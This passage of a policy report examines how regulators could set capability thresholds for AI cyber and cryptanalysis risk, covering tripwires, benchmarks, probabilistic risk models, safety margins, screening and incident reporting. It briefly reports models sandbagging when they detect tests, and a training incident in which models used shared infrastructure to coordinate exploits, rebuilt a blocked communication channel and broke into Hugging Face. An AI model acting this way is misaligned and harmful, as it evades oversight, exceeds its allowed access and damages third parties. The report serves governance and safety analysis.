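Few people would dispute the first premise, but how narrowly the skill is defined matters. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which argues for replacing compute thresholds with tests of specific tasks, points out that a model can answer detailed questions about a chemical weapon's ingredients without being able to design a workable way to make one. A test of knowledge would flag that model even though it lacks the more dangerous skill.

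The third premise explains why the warning has to come early. Cyber safeguards take too long to build for a developer to wait until the first sign of danger. Anthropic had no such safeguards ready for a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in November it was still holding back new models while it improved its filters.

The second premise matters most, because without it a general index would do the same job at lower cost. AlphaFold 2 is a clear example of one skill improving sharply without the others. The evidence on exploit development is weaker, since Mythos Preview improved at many other things too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, says only that some systems "might have dangerous capabilities in certain areas" despite poor general scores.

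Domain tests are useful even if narrow jumps are rare. If exploit development always rose exactly in step with general ability, a regulator would still need to know which score on the general index corresponds to dangerous exploits, and could find out only by testing models on exploits. If narrow jumps do happen, the regulator also has to keep testing after finding that score, because the relationship may not hold for the next model.

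### Choosing the threat

Karnofsky (2024) sets five conditions for a good tripwire. The capability must be part of a believable route to harm. The safeguards must be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems plausible. The capability must carry either a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion. Its description must be precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test. Finally, the capability must be one that might arrive fairly soon.

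Karnofsky proposed six tripwires that might meet these conditions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns persuasion, one concerns automated AI research, and two concern cyberattacks. The broader cyber tripwire is the ability to raise a moderately funded state's hacking programme to the level of the best intelligence services. The narrower one is the ability to greatly speed up the discovery of valuable vulnerabilities and exploits. Karnofsky listed it separately because a model without broad hacking skills might still excel at this work, which seemed to suit language models.

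He thought the case for the narrower tripwire was weaker than for some of the others, because an attacker needs much more than an exploit and software makers could use the same skill to repair their products. But many powerful exploits might arrive faster than defenders could patch them. His main example was NotPetya, a 2017 attack that relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, which only just reaches his lower figure for damage.

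Karnofsky published this list sixteen months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was possible to pick the right skill well in advance. Choosing a domain does not require predicting when the jump will come.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* appeared in February 2026, less than two months before the announcement. It advises companies to start from the worst plausible outcomes, list the steps an attacker would have to take, and identify those where AI would remove an obstacle. The thresholds of the Forum's members had mostly settled on two scenarios: a model greatly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out a whole attack by itself.

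A jump in exploit development alone fits neither scenario well. A model that writes better exploits may be most useful to skilled attackers, who can manage the rest of the operation themselves. The Forum acknowledges that companies generally have no thresholds for help given to such attackers. Its five suggested warning signs include discovering a new zero-day exploit, but not turning a publicly known vulnerability into an attack before users have installed the patch, which Mythos Preview learned to do in hours.

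### Choosing what to measure

The simplest indicator for a single domain is training compute, with a threshold set specifically for that domain. The 2023 US executive order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers of models above either threshold had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

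The biological threshold had the usual advantages of a compute threshold, and applying it didn't require testing a model on dangerous biology. It also covered much smaller projects than the general threshold. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for a run of 10^25 operations, a run of 10^23 costs about $140,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

The lower threshold still did not measure what a model could do, and AlphaFold 2 made its leap with less compute than the threshold. An even lower threshold would cover a lot of harmless research. Puri calculated that the compute for a single academic experiment in protein structure prediction could also produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A compute limit strict enough to prevent misuse on that scale would also block the experiment.

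In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) developed a test-based indicator for cyberattacks. They looked for a test that outsiders had checked, that was closely related to real attacks, and on which leading models could still improve. They rejected Cybench because models already scored about 93 percent, and chose "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network.

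This test measures both how many steps of an attack a model completes and whether it finishes the attack. GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, though with a smaller token budget than later models. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 and Opus 4.6 completed 16, but none of the three finished the attack. Anterola and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off when a model finishes it. A regulator who also tracked the average number of steps would have seen models getting closer for months beforehand.

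Anterola and colleagues want to track exploit development separately from vulnerability discovery, but the next alarm on their scale uses CyberGym, which measures both together. They say CyberGym leaves plenty of room for higher scores, with a top score of about 20 percent, but Mythos Preview had scored 83 percent three months before they published. ExploitGym would isolate exploit development better, because a crash alone earns no credit. Irregular released another suitable test in June 2026. According to Axios, its tasks include running code on a remote machine, gaining extra privileges and reaching a restricted network.

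Standard tests like these cost little to repeat, but they become too easy as models improve. Karnofsky would therefore pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within about a year. For his narrower cyber tripwire, testers would give professional vulnerability researchers early access to a model and guidance on using it, then check whether the researchers found and exploited vulnerabilities much faster. To test exploit development alone, the testers could give the researchers a list of known vulnerabilities to exploit. A limit eval is slow and expensive, so a developer would normally start with easier tests. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test is left that could show it is safe, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as though the danger is real.

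*Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes a test that closely resembles the real danger. It gives an AI agent the current source code of real software, with no hints or internet access, and checks whether the agent can run its own code on the target. Zero is the only acceptable score. The result is easy to interpret, but the first success means that a model already has the dangerous skill, so advance warning requires an easier test.

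### A fixed level or a probability?

Most companies describe their thresholds in words, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases like "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of cyber thresholds. It adds that companies often compare a new model with existing AI, so each small increase in danger can seem acceptable, and that they often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

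A few developers have used numerical thresholds. The coding company Magic set one at the point where a model makes it ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. One of Meta's scenarios involves vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but later removed this figure.

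Jackson and colleagues object that even a precise cut-off classes a model just below it as safe and one just above it as dangerous. They would estimate the probability of harm with a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors that affect an outcome and how strongly each affects the others. When new evidence about one factor comes in, a computer updates the probabilities of the others.

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that the chance of a damaging wave of break-ins next year depends on how well a new model writes exploits and how quickly organisations install patches:

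| | Fast patching | Slow patching |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes expert-level exploits | 5% | 30% |
| The model writes weaker exploits | 1% | 5% |

Before any tests, a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model writes expert-level exploits and a 50 percent chance of fast patching. The overall chance of the break-ins is then:

0.2 × (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30%) + 0.8 × (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5%) ≈ 6%

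If an ambiguous test result raises the first estimate from 20 to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to about 10 percent. If a clear result raises the first estimate to 90 percent, the overall chance is 16 percent. A regulator who had set the threshold at 10 percent would act even on the ambiguous result, which might not have counted in a pass-or-fail test.

But suppose somebody persuades the regulator that the chance of fast patching is 90 percent. The overall chance then falls to 7 percent, even after the clear test result, and the alarm does not go off, although the model is just as good at writing exploits as before. This might be the right conclusion if defenders really have improved, but it lets a company that wants to launch a model argue about patching speed rather than about the model.

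Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing. The factors include how convincing the phishing messages are, who sends them, how many of them defenders detect and how quickly defenders adapt. Phishing is common enough to provide some data, but data on attacks with AI-written exploits is much scarcer, so a network for exploit development would rely more on expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts often disagree about such threats. They also acknowledge that someone must keep revising the network, and that statistics cannot determine how much risk society should accept.

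Anterola and colleagues use a simpler risk estimate. They multiply the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a successful attack does, then compare the totals with and without AI. They start with an estimated global cost of cybercrime of $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their main assumptions, a developer of a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have to cut misuse to about 1.5 percent of the level expected with public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies about $67 billion of added harm a year with public access. The figure is highly uncertain because they chose many of the inputs themselves for illustration.

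These calculations are more useful for deciding where to set a threshold than for deciding whether a model has crossed it. A probability of harm accounts for defenders, attackers and access to the model, which all matter for policy, but a test result is quicker to obtain and harder to dispute. Anterola and colleagues therefore use the calculations for the first purpose and test results for the second. They would keep their lowest threshold, the first complete attack, even if their estimate of the harm changed.

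### How hard should testers try?

A model's score depends on how many tokens it can use on each attempt. In the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues would therefore fix the limit at 100 million tokens and make every company use the same test software. Without a fixed limit, a developer could keep a model below the threshold by allowing it fewer tokens.

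A fixed testing budget makes results comparable, but attackers can spend more. A regulator could therefore require a second round of tests at ten times the budget for any model that came close to the alarm. Results also depend on the tools a model is given. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testers commonly give models direct access to hacking tools to bring out their full ability, but that each company does this differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

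Anterola and colleagues would run a fixed number of attempts, calculate a confidence interval for the success rate, and sound the alarm if the lower end of the interval is above zero. They want to keep one lucky run from setting off the alarm, but this rule does not prevent that, because a single success in ten attempts already gives a 95 percent interval that starts at about 0.3 percent. If the rule required the interval to start above 5 percent, a model would need three successes in ten attempts to set off the alarm.

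Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and a short test can easily miss one. To be 95 percent confident that a model's true success rate is below 4 percent, testers would need to see it fail about 74 times in a row. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that would take 7.4 billion tokens. Testers may need fewer tokens if they run ten attempts first, check how many steps the model completed, and run more only if it came close to finishing.

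### What must the developer do?

A threshold should match each alarm level with a standard that the safeguards must meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies do this and promise to pause development or release if they cannot meet the standard. The safety organisation SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 such criteria and found a median score of 18 percent. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, which does not commit them to act.

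The four proposals ask for very different responses:

| Proposal | What it measures | What sets off the alarm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's narrower cyber tripwire | How much a model speeds up finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | A dramatic speed-up | Strong safeguards, or a delay |
| Frontier Model Forum's guidance | Several kinds of cyber test, judged together | Each company's own threshold | More tests or safeguards, often in stages |
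| Jackson and colleagues' network | The probability of harm | A level of risk that society must choose | Limits on development or release, or better safeguards |
| 2023 US order's biological threshold | Training compute | More than 10^23 operations | A report to the government |

Karnofsky's tripwire would have fitted the 2026 jump best, because it concerns the right skill and requires a developer to act. Its weakness is the word "dramatic", which a company would have to replace with a number before testing. The Forum's guidance is less vulnerable to a single misleading test because it uses several kinds of evidence, but a company could use that flexibility to explain away one alarming result. The US order had the clearest trigger of the four but required the least in response.

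### How wide must the safety margin be?

Suppose testers examine a developer's best model every T months, safeguards take L months to build, and a jump between two tests may add J months of progress at once.

In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level, so nobody acts. Over the next T months, ordinary progress continues and the jump occurs as well. The alarm goes off at the next test, and models keep improving for another L months while the developer builds the safeguards. To have them ready in time, the developer needs:

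safety margin ≥ T + L + J

Suppose that T and L are both three months. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend in cyber skill and Mythos Preview about 7, so these can serve as examples of a small and a large jump. To turn months into a test result, suppose also that the danger begins when models can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The last column assumes that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026.

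| Progress between tests | Margin needed | Task length that sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 months | 17 hours |
| A jump like GPT-5.5's | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 months | 11 hours |
| A jump like Mythos Preview's | 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 months | 6 hours |

The calculation requires a good estimate of the trend. A designer who wanted a 13-month margin and used AISI's earlier doubling time of 8 months would have set the alarm at 13 hours. At the faster pace, models would have gone from 13 to 40 hours in only 7.6 months, more than five months sooner than planned.

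The value of J is even less certain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Mythos Preview's lead runs up to 13 months, which would require a margin of 19. The lead is also measured against the best models from all companies, so a developer whose previous model was two months behind them would see a jump of nine months in its own results. No practical margin covers every possible jump, so somebody has to decide how large a jump to prepare for.

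Because large jumps are rare, a wide margin usually restricts users too early. If progress is steady, a 13-month margin sets off the alarm 10 to 13 months before models become dangerous. The safeguards are ready three months later and then restrict users for at least seven months before anybody needs them. With a 6-month margin, the safeguards might be ready just in time. Early restrictions reduce the developer's sales and hinder defenders who rely on working exploits.

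Whether this is worth paying for depends on how likely a jump is and how much harm it would do. Suppose that the safeguards cost $10 million a month in lost business and other harm to users, so seven unnecessary months cost $70 million. If there is a 5 percent chance of a large jump at the critical time, the wider margin pays for itself when it would prevent at least:

$70 million ÷ 0.05 = $1.4 billion of damage

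An attack as costly as NotPetya would easily exceed that. But if the safeguards cost $100 million a month, the damage would have to be at least $14 billion, and the narrower margin might be the better choice. According to the Carnegie Endowment's earlier paper on if-then commitments, one purpose of a tripwire is to spare harmless models from costly safeguards, and a very wide margin partly defeats that purpose.

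### Making an early alarm cheaper

Testing models during training shortens the wait between tests and can also split a jump into smaller parts. The early version of Mythos Preview roughly matched GPT-5.5, so it was perhaps three months ahead of trend. Tests of both versions would have shown a jump of three months followed by one of four. With monthly tests, and no more than four months of jump between them, the margin shrinks to:

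1 + 3 + 4 = 8 months

This is an optimistic calculation, because a skill might appear all at once late in training. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. Testing at these stages would not guarantee monthly results, so a regulator who wanted them would have to ask for tests on set dates and include models that only the developer's staff use. The schedule should not depend on the developer first noticing an unusual gain, since the tests are meant to find one.

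A developer can also build safeguards before it needs them. It could train its filters, agree on who will get special access and rehearse the change, but leave ordinary users unrestricted until the alarm goes off. If this preparation reduces L from three months to one, the margin becomes:

1 + 1 + 4 = 6 months

This is as narrow as the original margin for steady progress but still allows for a fairly large jump. The developer pays for the preparation early, while users face restrictions only later. Stronger protection against theft is harder to leave until the last month because it may require new buildings, equipment and working habits.

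A developer can also reduce the margin by promising to halt training and use of the model as soon as the alarm goes off, so that the model does not improve while the developer builds the safeguards. In the original example, this would reduce the margin for a large jump from 13 months to 10. But the halt would not stop competitors, and a thief could still steal the model if the missing safeguard was better security.

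Finally, a regulator could set two alarms, an outer one 13 months before the dangerous level and an inner one 6 months before it. The outer alarm would require monthly tests, a limit eval and the preparation of safeguards. The inner alarm would require the developer to switch the safeguards on. With steady progress, users would face no restrictions until about six months before the dangerous level. If a jump like Mythos Preview's carried a model past both alarms between two quarterly tests, the developer would still have three months to finish the safeguards.

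The outer alarm would go off often, mostly for models that turned out to be harmless. A company might start to treat it as a formality and run the closer tests carelessly. The rule should set a deadline for those tests and specify who outside the company checks them. It should also treat a missed deadline as though the model had set off the inner alarm, so that the company gains nothing by delaying.

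## When would single-domain thresholds fail, and what other triggers would help?

A threshold for one domain works only if someone has thought to write it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Cryptography keeps data private and proves who sent it, and cryptanalysis is the search for ways to break it. The software vulnerabilities discussed so far are mostly programmers' mistakes, which the maker can fix with a patch. The new weaknesses are in the mathematics of a cryptographic method, so even a perfectly written program that uses the method has them, and the remedy is to switch to a different method.

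The companies did not name the affected methods. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

### A skill missing from the lists

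OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Five more are on a research list, including nuclear weapons and a model's ability to hide its skills during tests. Neither list names cryptanalysis. The cybersecurity category is broad enough to include it, but its thresholds concern vulnerabilities, exploits and complete attacks, so a mathematical weakness that nobody can yet use in practice would probably not reach them. As of April 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

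Both companies tested for the skill anyway. They said they wanted to know what their models could do before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Neither company cited a threshold or legal duty as its reason for telling the government. California's SB 53 would not have required a report, because a discovery made during a test is not one of its four kinds of critical safety incident.

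*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the companies' responsibilities to the White House Accord. Six AI companies had signed the accord in September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord may have made the companies more willing to talk to officials, but they are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries came before or after it.

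Voluntary disclosure gave the government a useful warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods. But another developer could have found the same weaknesses and kept them secret, or sold the model that found them, without crossing any threshold for cryptanalysis.

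The best reply is that companies and regulators can extend their lists as evidence appears, and in this case some appeared four months before the joint statement. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened any system in use, but they were a public sign that the skill deserved its own test.

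OpenAI tracks a skill if it meets five criteria. The skill must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must be able to measure the skill. The harm must be severe, impossible to achieve with older tools, and either immediate or beyond repair. Cryptanalysis arguably meets all of these except measurability. The harm would be beyond repair, for example, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once somebody breaks the encryption, and no later upgrade would make those messages secret again.

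Measuring the skill is harder because undiscovered weaknesses give testers no known answers to check against. But AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much protection remains. Testers could record how many rounds a model can break and what resources each attack takes. This would give a graded score that rises before any attack on the full cipher succeeds.

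A regulator could also define each domain more broadly, such as "breaking the security of widely used computer systems by any means". This would leave fewer gaps, but a single score for the whole domain would dilute a jump in cryptanalysis, just as a general index dilutes a jump in cyber skill. The legal definition should therefore be broad, with separate tests and scores for the skills within it.

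Tests can miss even a listed skill if testers elicit it poorly or the model detects the test and underperforms. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A low score is therefore only limited evidence of safety.

### Tools that defenders need

Attackers and defenders use many of the same skills, so a false alarm can deprive defenders of useful tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples. In a US government competition, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, that company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. CSIS concludes that governments should avoid restricting such models too heavily and make sure defenders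 can use them before attackers do.

Delay is harmful if attackers are about to get similar models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A false alarm that withheld the best tools for three of those months would do damage.

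Cryptanalysis has defensive uses too. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that AI had become good at it at an ideal time, because the world is moving to new cryptographic methods and researchers are still examining the candidates. Researchers found the weakness in HAWK before anyone depended on the scheme.

But an alarm doesn't have to lead to a ban. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating. It still planned a broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Under such an arrangement, a false alarm does little to hinder approved defenders.

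It is a greater burden on those the developer hasn't approved, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a hospital with no security staff. A rule could reduce this burden by setting a deadline for decisions on applications and requiring developers to accept small organisations as well as large companies.

The restrictions should last longer when defenders need more time to make repairs. A browser company can sometimes patch a bug in days, but replacing a cryptographic method across the internet takes years. A false alarm about cryptanalysis could therefore restrict useful research for a long time, but missing a real advance could expose systems that nobody can repair quickly.

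### Many thresholds to argue over

A regulator covering ten domains would have to settle the threat, test, score and required response for each. It would have to revisit many of those forty decisions as models became too capable for the tests. Companies could contest any of these decisions, and small developers would find it hardest to pay for the work.

The regulator can keep most of the testing cost down by starting with short tests. Suppose a short test costs $20,000 per domain and a thorough one costs $1 million. Running all ten thorough tests would cost $10 million. If the short tests show that only one domain needs closer study, the bill is:

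10 × $20,000 + $1 million = $1.2 million

This saving depends on short tests that rarely miss a dangerous skill. It also doesn't stop companies from negotiating, or from loosening their own rules, as Anthropic did when it gave up its fixed safety levels. A regulator has some protection if it must publish every threshold and explain every change, because outsiders can then see when a company has won a concession, which is much harder when the thresholds are vaguely worded.

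Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if discovering a dangerous skill brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. They think this could be especially harmful because the public still depends on large developers for much of what it knows about AI risks.

A regulator could largely remove this incentive to stay ignorant by requiring the tests regardless of what the developer expects them to show, having outsiders check them, and treating an untested model as if it had failed. But this works only for tests that somebody has already specified, so it would not have made Anthropic and OpenAI search for unknown weaknesses in cryptography.

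### Triggers without a named domain

Some triggers do not require anybody to choose the dangerous skill in advance. They help with different parts of the four-question test, and some act only after harm has begun:

| Trigger | What sets it off | Main question it helps with | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size or spending | A budget above a set amount | Scope | Before harm |
| Designation | A regulator's decision about one model | Scope | Before harm, if the regulator learns of the danger in time |
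| Broad screening | The largest lead over trend in any tested domain | Measurement | Before harm |
| Incident reports | An accident, a near miss or, under a wider rule, an alarming discovery | Obligation | Before or after harm, depending on what companies must report |
| Signals from the field | A rise in real attacks | Measurement | After harm |

### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers, whatever models they build. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. US regulators already treat many financial companies this way, because financial products change quickly and a firm's conduct can make a safe product risky.

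A company's budget is also easier to define than a model's training compute. Officials who count compute have to decide whether to include failed runs that the developer restarts, and how to count a model that keeps learning after release. Compute thresholds may also miss capable small models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

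One duty they suggest would be particularly useful for narrow jumps. A covered company would have to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in models it was training, storing or using. Between these disclosures, it would also have to report major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability. Nobody would need to name a domain or decide what counts as a new model. This duty could have covered both the 2026 jump in exploit development and the cryptographic discoveries, even if the models had used less than 10^26 FLOP and nobody outside the company had access to them.

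Covering more companies does not by itself solve the measurement problem, because each company would still have to notice the new skill. A developer might also try to avoid coverage by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such an attempt would be obvious.

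They help less with dangerous models from small companies. In the earlier example, a company used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train somebody else's model to write exploits. At the prices assumed for the 10^25 threshold, this would cost about $1.7 million, far below $1 billion. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has a lower trigger, but it would miss this company too. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill covers companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous skills spread widely, and recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

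California's SB 53 already has thresholds for both developers and models, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. The duty to assess catastrophic risks now applies to models above 10^26 FLOP, and the Legislature could extend it to every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer builds. That would cover capable models below the threshold if the company had trained, or intended to train, at least one model above it.

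A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes rules under government supervision, could also bind these companies. A proposal published by Lawfare would make membership compulsory for all frontier developers and give the rules the force of law. Such a body could respond to a new skill faster than a legislature, but its members would have an interest in keeping the rules weak. The proposal relies on the body's governance and the supervising agency to prevent weak rules.

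### Letting a regulator add a model

The European Commission's power to designate individual models can fill gaps that fixed rules leave. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Commission can also amend the EU Act's thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal AI standards centre develop a definition that changes over time and is based on the capabilities relevant to the risks.

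A regulator can use this power only if it knows about the danger. A regulator relying on outside testers who had seen only the early version of Mythos Preview would have had little reason to single out the model. To act in time, officials need test results or reports from inside the company.

Designation also gives officials wide discretion. They might target a company for political reasons, or hesitate to confront a powerful one. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and giving companies a fast appeal would help, but officials could not publish everything about a secret weakness like those disclosed in December. A judge or an independent panel would have to review that evidence in private.

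### Screening every domain

A regulator could give models many short tests and look for the largest departure from trend:

screening result = the most months ahead of trend in any domain

The earlier example, a model 12 months ahead in cyber alone, has a screening result of 12 months but an average of 1.2 months.

The drawback is that more tests produce more false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests 40 domains, and random error in each result has a standard deviation of two months. If the alarm is set at four months, a model that is exactly on trend has only a 2.3 percent chance of setting it off in any one domain. But if the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

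1 − 0.977^40 ≈ 60 percent

The regulator could raise the alarm level to six months, or keep it at four and repeat the test with new tasks in any domain that exceeds it. The last column below shows how often each rule would catch a model that was really seven months ahead in one domain, as Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview in cyber:

| Rule | False alarm for a model on trend | Seven-month jump caught |
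|---|---|---|
| Four months ahead, one test | 60% | 93% |
| Six months ahead, one test | 5% | 69% |
| Four months ahead on two tests in a row | 2% | 87% |

Repeating the test works best in this example, and an ordinary model would need only about one repeat on average. Repeating would work less well in practice if both rounds shared a fault, such as answers that had leaked into the training data.

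Screening also needs a test and a reliable trend line for each domain, so a screen without a cryptography test would have missed the December discoveries. Screening can still cover more skills than a list of dangerous domains, because nobody has to show how a skill could lead to catastrophe before adding it. Many of the jumps it finds will be harmless, perhaps in chess or translation, so an alarm should lead to an investigation of the skill's possible uses before anyone restricts the model.

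### Reporting accidents and discoveries

Mandatory incident reporting rules clearly require companies to tell somebody what has happened, but their value depends on what counts as an incident. If the law requires a report only after death or major damage, it comes too late for the first victims, though it may still protect others.

Near misses can provide an earlier warning. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in. If the law had required OpenAI to promptly report the outage and its cause, a regulator could have asked for a fuller investigation while there was still time to prevent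 the break-in.

New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's law and the EU code vary the deadline by severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Officials also need enough staff to recognise the important reports. Ziosi and colleagues list how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks.

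A legislature could extend the reporting duty to alarming discoveries, including those that developers make in their own tests. Disclosures like the one the companies made voluntarily about cryptography would then be mandatory, and the duty would apply before anyone had used the weakness. The law should not penalise a company merely for reporting a discovery, since that would discourage developers from looking. It could penalise only concealment and let officials decide separately whether the model needed restrictions.

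Such reports would have to be confidential at first. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings and withheld their methods, since publishing them could have helped attackers. But partial disclosure also caused confusion. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that, after the government's first warnings, experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of mixed messages and falling cryptocurrency prices before the companies and the White House coordinated their statements. A reporting law should therefore specify both who must tell the government and who will tell the public.

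### Watching for real attacks

Regulators can also watch what attackers do. The companies behind the August open letter predicted that AI models would carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Regulators could check that forecast by counting attacks on real organisations and asking investigators whether the attackers had used AI.

This evidence doesn't depend on a developer's honesty or on anyone's choice of benchmark. But it appears only after attackers have acquired a new skill and used it, so no one can use it to detect a jump before harm begins. It also doesn't show which model, if any, a regulator should restrict, because attackers may combine several models and improve their own tools at the same time.

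Attack data is more useful for correcting thresholds that already exist. Suppose regulators expect serious harm when models can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours, but investigators trace a wave of damaging attacks to models that can complete only 20-hour tasks. The dangerous level is then lower than the regulators assumed, so they need to lower the alarm level to keep the same safety margin. If attacks stay rare after models pass 40 hours, regulators should be slower to raise the alarm level than they would be to lower it, since safeguards may be keeping attacks rare.
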